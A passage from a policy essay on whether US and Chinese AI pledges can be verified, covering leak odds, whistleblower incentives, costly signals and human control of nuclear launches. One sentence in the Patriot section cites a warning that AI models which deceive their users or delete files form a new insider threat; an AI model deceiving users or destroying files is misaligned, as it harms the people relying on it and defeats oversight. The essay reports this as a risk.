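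It is harder to find out what the chips are for. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in April 2026, Huawei said its chips would support it but did not say which stage of training had used them. Outsiders also had a leaked investor transcript to study, so commercial secrets do get out of China. American companies can be secretive too, and Epoch AI often can't tell who is using an American data center.

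Insiders are the other main source of evidence. If 1,000 people know about a secret program and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 63%. If fear of punishment and the lack of a free press cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one talks falls to about 10%. The real odds depend on how loyal the staff are and how much each of them knows. Scher suggests raising the odds with rewards and with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

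AI may soon reduce the number of people who could leak a secret program. If AI systems do most of the research, 100 people might run a program that once needed 1,000, and the chance of a leak would fall from 63% to about 10% even in the more open country. With the penalty and gain from the start of the chapter, the pledge would then fail to deter cheating there, as it already did in the closed country. However, Scher notes that inspectors could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise.

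In the United States, a leak can also prompt other institutions to act. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported some of the contents, including a program that had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War for seven years. Congress began to investigate within weeks.

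The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program hidden for much longer. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning such weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Two cases can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that hidden breaches are exposed sooner in more open countries, though still not quickly.

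This difference affects how much each side should trust the other. Suppose that Washington and Beijing each see a 30% chance that the other is secretly breaking the training pledge, and that a year of watching would expose a breach 60% of the time in the United States and 10% of the time in China. After a year without a revelation, Beijing's suspicion should fall to 15%, but Washington's only to 28%. If breaking the pledge gained either government 20 and exposure carried a penalty of 100, the expected penalty would be 60 for Washington and 10 for Beijing, so the pledge would bind only Washington. China's secrecy therefore hurts a restrained Chinese government, which gets almost no credit for holding back.

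The difficulty of detecting breaches also makes Washington less willing to make any pledges. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a European policy paper about military AI, argues that rules requiring human control make strategic sense only alongside verifiable international commitments.

Openness can also make a country look less honest than it is. If the United States and China each broke four promises, with the same chances of exposure as before, outsiders would probably learn of two or three American breaches and no Chinese ones. A rival that counted only the breaches it knew about would wrongly judge China more trustworthy.

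A closed state can make breaches easier to detect. China, for example, could publish its data center permits or let foreign engineers visit a site. This would be a costly signal, because an aggressive government would have something to hide and so would lose more from openness than a restrained one. Visits to a few sites chosen by the government would prove much less, since it could keep a secret program elsewhere.

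### *Decoding Intentions* three years on

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, was an early attempt to apply costly signals to AI. It sorts possible measures by Quek's four kinds of cost. Public policy statements tie a government's hands, licensing rules and testing facilities are sunk costs, tools that account for the use of chips in data centers impose installment costs, and spending on making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost.

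Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined military AI, American efforts to promote "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties, and companies' releases of language models. They found that signals can be unintentionally costly. For example, promoting democratic AI could alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

The company case raises the problem of observation most directly. Anthropic held back its Claude model until a competitor released something similar, which the study treated as a sign that the company was willing to avoid a rush to market. Anthropic lost an early lead by waiting, but outsiders could not observe the delay at the time and learned that a finished model had existed because the company told them afterwards.

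CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes a trade-off between transparency and security. A government that published the layout of a data center to reassure its rival might also help a thief or a saboteur. The summary therefore advises policymakers to consider how and through which channel to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it.

Several of the signals available in 2023 have since weakened. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) records that Daniels wrote about Biden's order on AI in December of that year, stressing the importance of clear signals. Trump later revoked the order, which ended its reporting requirement. Companies had sent their reports to the American government, not to rivals, but a legislator could demand them or an official could leak them. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause.

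Camp and Bachman (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 55 countries endorsed the American declaration on responsible military use of AI. But after the change of administration, Camp and Bachman could not tell whether officials would carry out the remaining instructions in Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Epoch AI has begun to account for the world's chips from outside, without government funding or agreement.

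### Pledges that nobody can check

A pledge can be worth something even if nobody can check it. A state that would lose by breaking its word (g < 0) complies even when q is zero. This condition is stronger than self-commitment, which gives a state reason to keep its pledge only if others believe it.

States may have their own reasons to keep a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but because of the automation they did not properly understand what the system was doing. According to CNAS (2026), the military effectively took the Patriot out of service after the second incident. CNAS also warns that AI models that deceive their users or delete files are a new kind of insider threat. Commanders who have learned these lessons have reason to keep machines away from nuclear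 launches. The Patriot incidents also show that a military can keep people in the loop, as promised, and still lose control.

Other officers may see more to gain from automation. IAPS points out that AI can speed up military decisions enough to give a decisive advantage in an intense war, and a government that feared a sudden strike on its leaders might want its retaliation to be just as fast. A rival can't observe which view prevails inside another country's command, but it can look for indirect evidence in military doctrine, budgets, officer training and the response to accidents. This evidence reveals something about g even when q is close to zero, and a pledge that fits it is more credible.

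A public pledge can also raise q a little by making clear to insiders what counts as a breach. Scher proposes that leaders declare it a serious offense to take part in a secret AI program, even on a superior's orders, and cites Schlesinger's instruction to the CIA as a precedent. The Lima sentence would be easier to enforce if both governments issued it as an order to the officers who run their nuclear command systems. An engineer who then discovered that software could launch a missile without approval would know this was a violation and might tell someone.
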